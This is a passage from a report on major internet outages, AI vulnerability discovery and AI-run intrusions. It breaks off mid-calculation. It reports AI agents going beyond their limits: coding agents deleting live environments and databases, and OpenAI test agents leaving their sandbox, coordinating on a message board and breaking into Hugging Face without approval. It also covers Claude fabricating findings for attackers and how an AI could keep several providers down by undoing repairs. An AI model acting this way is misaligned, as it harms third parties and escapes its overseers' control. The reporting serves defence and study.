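CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon starts early in the boot process so that it is already running when malicious software tries to load. CrowdStrike regularly sends it files describing new signs to look for. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent a file that made Windows crash.

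The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it had affected about 8.5 million devices by then. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but more than a hundred times the number Slammer is known to have infected. The effects were broad because large organisations run CrowdStrike's software on machines that provide critical services.

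CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. One type of file had 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every earlier file of that type accepted anything in the last field, so the program never looked for a 21st value. The new file required a particular value there. When the program tried to read it, it read memory past the end of its list and crashed the operating system.

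CrowdStrike had tested this type of file, but always with a last field that accepted any value. It had built a second program to catch bad files before release, but on the mistaken assumption that customers' computers would supply all 21 values. The company also sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first. It has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive such files.

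Withdrawing the file helped only the computers that had not yet received it. Someone had to fix each of the others by hand unless the organisation's administrators could automate the job, as TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon to be back online.

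A trusted update can reach more machines than a worm, and it needs no exploit because customers have already agreed to accept it. The flaw in CrowdStrike's update would probably have been of limited use to an attacker. According to CrowdStrike, it did not allow writing to arbitrary memory, so it could crash a computer but probably not give an attacker control of it. NotPetya shows the damage attackers can do when they get into an update channel that delivers working programs, even one much smaller than those of the big software companies, as MEDoc's was.

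### Failures that got in the way of their own repair

Amazon's outage of October 2025 began with a race condition in its DNS software, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan listing the addresses at which customers could reach the DynamoDB database. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these plans.

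1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, another Enactor put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The other Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, and every address for the database in that region disappeared.

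After that, no Enactor could apply any plan, and engineers had to repair the records by hand. Amazon ran three Enactors so that the system would keep working if one failed, but the fault could occur only with more than one running.

The engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and had restored the addresses after about two and a half hours. Full recovery took another twelve hours because the first failure had set off others. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its connections to many of them and tried to reconnect to all of them at once. It had so many to reach that its attempts expired before it could finish, so it started again and made no progress. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually fixed the problem by limiting new requests and restarting the software a few machines at a time.

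Another safeguard, automatic health checks, then made things worse. New servers were starting up before their network settings arrived, so the checks marked working equipment as broken, and the system took it out of service until engineers switched off that response. For nearly three hours, customers also couldn't open a support case.

ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) also lists Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services. But servers already running in Northern Virginia stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies.

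Facebook's 2021 outage was even more awkward to repair. ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week* traces the outage to a faulty change in the backbone routers, which coordinate traffic between the company's data centres. When the routers failed, the data centres could no longer communicate with one another. Engineers normally manage such equipment over the network, so the fault probably cut off their usual way of fixing it. That would help explain why Facebook's staff needed almost six hours to restore service.

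### Outages in which AI agents took part

None of these failures involved an AI agent, but by the end of 2025 companies were letting agents change live systems. The most disputed case comes from Amazon. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* summarises a Financial Times report based on people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was down for 13 hours. The outage mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which also cites the Financial Times. The newspaper reported a second AWS outage involving AI tools that month.

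Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the claim of a second AWS event was entirely false. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon added that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. It has since begun requiring a colleague to review access to live systems.

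The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon does not deny that Kiro was involved, though it calls that a coincidence, and its explanation implies that somebody had more access than they should have had. Excessive access explains how the agent was able to delete a working system but not why it chose to, and an engineer with the same access might have decided against it. The harm was small, and Amazon's review requirement would guard against a bad decision by either an agent or an engineer.

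In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site suffered four serious incidents in one week. During one of them, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Someone deleted the phrase before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon says that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

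Smaller cases are less disputed because the victims described them. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when a set-up mistake on a new laptop led the automation to treat the live site as safe to delete. It erased the network, the services and years of course data. AWS support staff helped Grigorev recover the data, and he blamed himself for letting the agent carry out every step without the checks that should have stopped it. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding tool Cursor wiped another company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. Nobody can intervene that quickly, so safeguards have to be in place before the agent starts.

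AI played an indirect part in a much larger series of outages that followed in November 2026. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within a few weeks. A communications failure grounded aircraft for hours. The Trump administration said it saw no sign that the latest outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, also thinks they probably weren't connected.

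The outages may still have had a common cause. AI tools have been finding so many software flaws that organisations are rushing to install fixes, and Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that some of those fixes brought systems down. AFP's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) also cites the systems' age. Bank executives and the National Security Agency gave Congress a similar explanation. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, quotes a congressional official who said organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

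That headline goes too far, since in this account people installed the faulty patches, and no AI attacked anything or made the mistake. But defenders do have to choose between testing each patch carefully, which leaves the flaw open for longer, and hurrying, which risks causing an outage. An AI that finds flaws faster than people can safely patch them makes this choice harder, even if nobody uses it to attack.

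### Why the internet as a whole kept working

Each of these failures affected only some systems. Slammer could infect only computers running one company's database software, and most of the large networks that carry long-distance traffic stayed stable while it spread. CrowdStrike's file did not affect Mac or Linux machines. Facebook withdrew only its own routes, and Amazon's DNS fault emptied the records for one service in one region. The internet has no central point of control, and its operators use different equipment and software, so a single fault rarely affects all of it.

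Repairs were also possible because the physical equipment survived and, in the accidents, no one was trying to stop them. Engineers at unaffected companies could still communicate, order replacements and download clean software. Even after NotPetya, Maersk's computers worked again once staff had reinstalled their software.

A deliberate attacker could try to remove both advantages. Attacking several providers at once would defeat the protection that customers get from keeping a copy of their systems with a second company. The attacker could also target what engineers need for recovery, such as backups, login records and the private networks they use to reach their equipment. Amazon and Facebook both lost some of these by accident. An attacker who stayed inside the systems could undo each repair as the engineers made it.

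This would be much harder than releasing a worm. Different providers have different flaws, so the attacker would need to gain access to each one separately and keep it secret until they had access to all of them. People have rarely had enough skilled hackers for that. A limited AI could change this, because many copies of it could work on separate providers at the same time and respond to repairs within seconds. The task would not require long-range prediction or exceptional persuasiveness, but it would probably require a steady supply of new vulnerabilities.

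Some defences would work no matter how clever the attacker was. An AI cannot reach a backup that has no connection to any network, and engineers can disconnect infected machines even if they do not understand the attack. Disconnecting the machines limits the damage, but it also cuts off the people who rely on them and makes the outage longer.

A similar attack could do more damage than the $10 billion estimated for NotPetya, because NotPetya spread from a single tax program and most of the world's companies escaped it. Maersk rebuilt its systems in ten days while its suppliers were mostly working normally. If thousands of large companies had to rebuild at the same time, they would compete for the same engineers and equipment, and many would probably take far longer.

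## AI systems that find flaws in software

An attacker who wanted to keep several large providers offline at once would need a steady supply of new vulnerabilities. Yarvin predicted that even infinite intelligence would not be infinitely better at finding them. AI companies have since published results on the practical question of whether a more capable AI finds many more flaws than a less capable one.

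### How Anthropic ran its search

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. It did not release the model to the public because the model was so good at breaking into software. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could fix their software before anyone else had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

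Anthropic's researchers searched for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly simple method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*.

1. The researchers put a program and its source code in an environment with no connection to the internet.
2. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that processes data from the internet might get a 5.
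3. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated ones. Their instructions amounted to little more than a request to find a vulnerability.
4. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It finished with a report or with the answer that there was no flaw.
5. Another copy read the reports and threw out those about trivial problems.

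People rarely had to help after the first instruction. The model found flaws, many of them ten or twenty years old, in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It would have let an outsider crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

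Another flaw had existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. FFmpeg numbers the parts of each video frame and reserves one number to mean "not yet assigned". Ordinary frames have too few parts to reach that number, but someone could make a file with a frame that does. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues doubt that an attacker could do much with the flaw.

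A flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software used on billions of devices, was more serious. It would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, so a fake bank site could look real. The mathematics behind the certificates was sound, and the mistake was in the program that checked them.

The model found a flaw in the kind of software that cloud companies use to keep customers' virtual machines separate from one another, but it could not turn the flaw into a working exploit.

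### Whether a stronger model finds more

Anthropic also gave the same tasks to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the models tried to build exploits for Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

In another test, the models tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects, starting from roughly 7,000 places where data enters them. Opus 4.6 caused around 250 crashes of the two mildest kinds and one worse crash. Mythos Preview caused 595 mild crashes and a handful of worse ones, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs. It was about twice as good as Opus 4.6 at causing mild crashes, but far better at the things an attacker would want. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this work, and Carlini and colleagues attribute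 the gain to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Yarvin's sentence is still literally true, since there is no infinite intelligence to test. But it is not very reassuring if one new model can produce ninety times as many working exploits as its predecessor.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and outsiders disagree about how exceptional it was. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of its expert-level hacking puzzles, which no earlier model had solved. But the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Within weeks of the announcement, Resilient Cyber also reported that the security company XBOW had found OpenAI's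 GPT-5.5, which anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could use, to be about as good at hacking. These objections weaken Anthropic's claim to be ahead, but they don't help Yarvin's argument, because more people can find flaws this way if several companies have such models.

Mozilla's results are also disputed. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version. A critic traced the 271 fixes to as few as three entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. One entry can cover many bugs, so both counts may be right, but the small number of entries is a reason not to assume that all 271 flaws were dangerous.

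### How many flaws were real, and how many are fixed

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The May figures below come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026). Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source program.

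| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Most of the candidate flaws are unconfirmed because nobody has had time to look at them. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94 per cent of them real. More than half of the reports to maintainers had been sent without this review.

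Many more flaws have been found in the partners' own software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws for Project Glasswing by October. Most of these are presumably in code that outsiders cannot inspect, so the total is hard to check.

The open-source findings are easier to check, and some of them look less serious than Anthropic first suggested. Early on, its contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of 198 reports. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both the model and the software's maintainers, the model called 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Maintainers probably know better whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. The maintainer of curl,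 a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports: three false alarms, one harmless bug and one real vulnerability. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's counts did not match, but still considers such tools very valuable for finding flaws.

Even if only half of the supposedly serious flaws are serious, there are thousands of them. Slammer needed one.

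### Newer models

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. A series of AI agents looked for flaws, confirmed them, judged whether an attacker could use them and wrote patches. One run confirmed 948 flaws and cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, reports that the system built a working exploit for every one.

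All 948 flaws would let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. An attacker without an account would first need another way in. According to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, but more than 600 apparently were not. OpenAI also found that stronger models discovered more vulnerabilities.

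Other measurements show rapid improvement. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models' scores rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The AI Security Institute estimated in spring 2026 that AI systems' ability to carry out cyber tasks on their own was doubling every 4.7 months, Resilient Cyber reported. Anthropic released its newest such model, Mythos 5.2, in November. It is better still at finding vulnerabilities, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026).

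A Google analysis found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to allow remote code execution (summarised in Kovacs, 2026, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*). Such flaws let an attacker run programs on a machine from elsewhere, which a worm needs to do.

Finding a flaw no longer requires a restricted model or an expert. *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in a WordPress add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. Such add-ons are much easier targets than OpenBSD, but attackers can choose them too.

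### Why an AI that is often wrong can still do this well

The code contains all the information the AI needs, and the AI can read all of it. Each attempt also costs little. Anthropic's runs on OpenBSD averaged less than $20 each. Finally, a computer can often check the result immediately. Software tools can detect when a program uses memory it should not touch, so a model can prove it has found such a flaw by triggering the error. Anthropic checked 112 Firefox flaws in this way before reporting them, and Mozilla confirmed them all. A model can therefore be wrong most of the time and still waste little human effort.

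Anthropic concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify. Other flaws don't cause a crash. If a website shows one customer another customer's records, for example, someone has to decide whether that was intended. Anthropic's dashboard also lists such flaws, but progress on them may be slower because each requires more judgement.

Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the next. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent, then:

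- 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent.
- 300 attempts give 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

As a rule of thumb, a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt needs about 3/p attempts for a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so a model twice as likely to succeed on each attempt needs about half as many.

An experiment from 2025 gives real values for p. The security researcher Sean Heelan tested several models on a Linux flaw that he already knew about, running each one 100 times. According to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*, OpenAI's o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. At those rates, o3 would need about 36 runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding the flaw, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 99. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been unable to find the flaw or may have missed it by chance,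 since a model with a 3 per cent chance per run would fail all 100 runs in about one of every 20 such experiments. During the same work, o3 also found a flaw that Heelan had not known about. Heelan writes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that he did this just by sending the model questions, without any tools or agents.

The formula overestimates the chance of success when attempts share a weakness. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance per attempt on half of all programs and no chance on the other half, because it doesn't understand how they work. Its average is still 1 per cent, but 300 attempts on a program chosen at random succeed only about half the time, and further attempts hardly help. Copies of one model are especially likely to share weaknesses. They may also keep finding the same flaw, which is why Anthropic gave each copy a different file.

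Attempts on somebody else's live system are not independent either. A failed attack may alert the defenders, who can block the attacker or repair the flaw, making later attempts less likely to succeed. The formula works best for an attacker who has a private copy of the software.

Using different models reduces shared blind spots. The security company Echo had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, search the same three open-source projects. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 potential issues by removing duplicates and false alarms. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

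### Whether defenders can repair flaws fast enough

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that powerful AI tools often favour defenders, who can search their own systems and repair flaws before attackers find them. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they cite Google's use of language models to improve fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of random inputs. Carlini and colleagues make a similar argument from the history of fuzzing. When fuzzing tools first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers. They did, but they have since become important to how developers secure open-source software.

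Defenders have the advantage of seeing code and settings that outsiders can't. Existing defences can also make a flaw difficult to exploit, according to Zhang, a Washington University expert quoted by WashU (2026). Repairs also last, so the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed "will never again be available to attackers", as Schneier (2026) writes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*.

How much a repair helps depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaw. Given Echo's results, a developer who fixed everything one model found would leave most of the issues the others found, so defenders should use more than one model. The results also suggest that many flaws remain undiscovered. On average, each of the three models found about 48 issues and each pair shared about 8. If their searches were independent, each model found roughly one issue in six, and the three projects contained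 about 300, well over twice the 121 the models found. This crude estimate would be too high if the models specialise in different kinds of flaw, and some of the issues may not be real vulnerabilities.

Repair is also much slower than discovery. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day to open-source maintainers, while the number of known patches rose by about 3 a day. The number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, so the true backlog is probably somewhat smaller. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, though this average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

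Companies can fix flaws faster in their own code. Customers of a scanning tool that Anthropic sells patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, far more than open-source maintainers had managed. OpenAI says that Linux maintainers are acting quickly on its findings, and its system writes a patch for each flaw, which should save them work. Someone still has to check that each patch doesn't break anything, and installing too many at once can cause outages, as it did in November 2026.

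Attackers have no such backlog. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Google's Threat Intelligence Group is highly confident that criminals have also used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day, which let them get past two-factor authentication, the extra check many services require after a password. Resilient Cyber calls it the first documented case of its kind.

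A patch protects users only once they install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build exploits for known flaws that many users had not yet patched. By convention, researchers usually wait about 45 days after a patch appears before they publish the details of a flaw. That is ample time for a laptop that updates itself overnight, but the Slammer worm spread through machines that were still unpatched months after Microsoft had released the fix.

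Some equipment never gets an update. Its manufacturer may have gone out of business or stopped supporting it, or the owner may not know it contains the faulty software. This is common with home routers, cameras and old machines that people are afraid to switch off. AI may add to the problem by making it easy to write small programs for a single purpose. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects many of these programs to remain on networks for a long time. When nobody can repair a flaw, finding it helps only the attacker, so defenders lose their main advantage.

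Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right that defenders of well-maintained software will win in the long run. Anthropic also expects this, but warns of a difficult transition. An AI that wanted to cause large outages, or that somebody used to cause them, could exploit the gap during that transition, and the gap may never close on neglected equipment.

### Who can use the strongest models

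AI companies try to give defenders a head start by restricting access to their models. In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power and water suppliers. In October it replaced the programme with three levels of access for security teams that pass its checks. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the models it offers to everyone else block most cybersecurity work. OpenAI has a similar scheme for vetted defenders. Governments can also intervene. eWeek reported in June that an American directive had forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model worldwide, though a successor was on general sale by October.

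These restrictions can fail. Within weeks of the first announcement, an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos through a contractor, according to a Bloomberg report that Resilient Cyber summarises. Blocking harmful requests is also difficult, because a program's owner and a thief can both make the same request to "find the flaws in this program". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that models often lack the context to tell the difference. They add that restrictions may backfire by keeping models from ordinary defenders, since determined attackers can train their own.

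Such restrictions don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot monitor how people use such a model or take it back, and users can train it to stop refusing requests. In April 2026, the security expert Alex Stamos told Platformer (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*) that open-weight models would catch up in about six months. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as good as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

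Few direct comparisons exist, so it is hard to say whether open-weight models have caught up on Stamos's schedule. Echo's study included a model from Z.ai, a company known for open-weight models, but the overlap between the three models doesn't show which was best. A lag of 6 to 12 months seems a reasonable guess. If abilities keep doubling every 4.7 months, a model that far behind would have between about a sixth and two-fifths of the leader's ability on the AI Security Institute's measure. The lag could matter a great deal in attacks on OpenBSD or Firefox, because their developers can use that time to fix the flaws stronger models find. It would matter much less for a neglected WordPress add-on, where free models were already good enough for a reporter who couldn't code.

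## Intrusions carried out mostly by AI

Finding a flaw is usually only the start of an attack. To steal a company's records or shut down its systems, an intruder typically has to get onto one machine, work out what else is on the network, collect passwords and move on to better-protected machines, and any of these steps can fail. Hackers used to do most of this work themselves, even with help from AI, but since 2025 AI systems have done most or all of it in several real intrusions.

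### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to GTG-1002, the company's name for a group it says is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

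People chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Many copies of Claude then surveyed the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of this tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. People also decided when Claude could use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take.

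The 80 to 90 per cent figure is a share of the labour, and the few decisions left to people were probably the most important. But the labour still matters, because skilled hackers are scarce. The group relied mostly on standard security tools that anyone can download, and the campaign didn't depend on any technical breakthrough. Claude operated the tools, at times making several requests a second.

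Claude was also unreliable. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign ended after Anthropic spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts and warning the organisations affected.

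Some security experts doubted the report. It names no victims and omits the technical traces that other companies would need to check their own records for the same attack. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender complained that it made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Another researcher, Dan Tentler, didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also sells Claude for cyber defence, so it has some interest in making the threat look serious. Its account of Claude's mistakes is easier to believe, since Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate how often Claude invents things.

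### Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is much better documented, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have all published accounts. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI later found that the test included 198 tasks no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving messages for one another on an internal server and looking for solutions elsewhere. Some guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers.

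METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The main events were:

- **8 July:** Agents that should have had no internet access began to reach the internet.
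- **11 July:** An agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time.
- **12 July:** Agents had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines, less than 13 hours after controlling just one program there.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- **20 July:** OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

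Nobody approved any of these steps. The operators of GTG-1002 had to sign off on each new stage, but OpenAI's staff did not know about the operation, despite having received warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking test but saw no need to stop it. In early July OpenAI took a compromised server offline, then resumed the tests two days later.

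Hugging Face detected the attack using a language model that sorts its security alerts. It then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

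The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The agents had copied four private code repositories and some internal data, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models or datasets. The harm was therefore far below $1 billion, partly because the agents were only looking for answers to a test. An attacker with the same access and a destructive aim could probably have done much more damage.

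OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for the test. In later experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its public products made agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside the task. This makes accidents with those products less worrying, but attackers can choose a model without such safeguards.

### Criminals and spies in 2026

Others have since deliberately used AI to run attacks. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watches for new security patches, works out what they fix and attacks machines that have not installed them. Its targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. Google believes this was the first attack in which no human took part. OpenAI's agents had done something similar four months earlier, though no one had ordered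 them to.

In another case investigated by Google, the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then set up a team of AI agents there. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and solved technical problems without an operator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. Poireault's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent designed to carry out a whole attack by itself. That month The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covered three more campaigns that relied on AI to varying degrees.

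None of these attacks is known to have caused serious harm in the sense used here. Google's investigators found that such tools are faster but less stealthy, and leave plenty of traces. Stealth would matter a lot in an attempt to take down several large internet providers at once. The 700 agents at Hugging Face show that AI can do the amount of work such an attempt would require. But they were caught within days, and nobody has shown publicly that AI agents can remain undetected in many well-defended networks for months.

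### Tests on simulated networks

Real intrusions are a poor way to compare models, because each has a different target and failures often go unreported. The UK's AI Security Institute therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. According to The Decoder, its network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the AI enters it without any passwords. The AI must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a paper that reuses results from the range, notes that a run can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

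In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. About a month later, a newer version of the same model finished twice as often. The Institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers planted no route for the AI to find.

| Model | Range | Runs completed |
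|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | none (average of 16 steps) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones figures come from the AI Security Institute, except for GPT-5.5's first result, which appeared in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The Zero Energy figures come from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra started a twelfth run, but an unrelated technical fault stopped it.

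GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The same article lists reasons for caution. The Institute had switched off the model's safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Most importantly, no security team was watching the network. In a real company, someone might have noticed the intruder and disconnected the machines.

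The National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless took the result seriously and said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

### Why small gains in reliability matter

A long attack gives an AI many chances to fail. If an attack has n steps, and the AI succeeds at each with probability p whatever happened before, its chance of completing all of them is p^n. For the 32 steps of The Last Ones:

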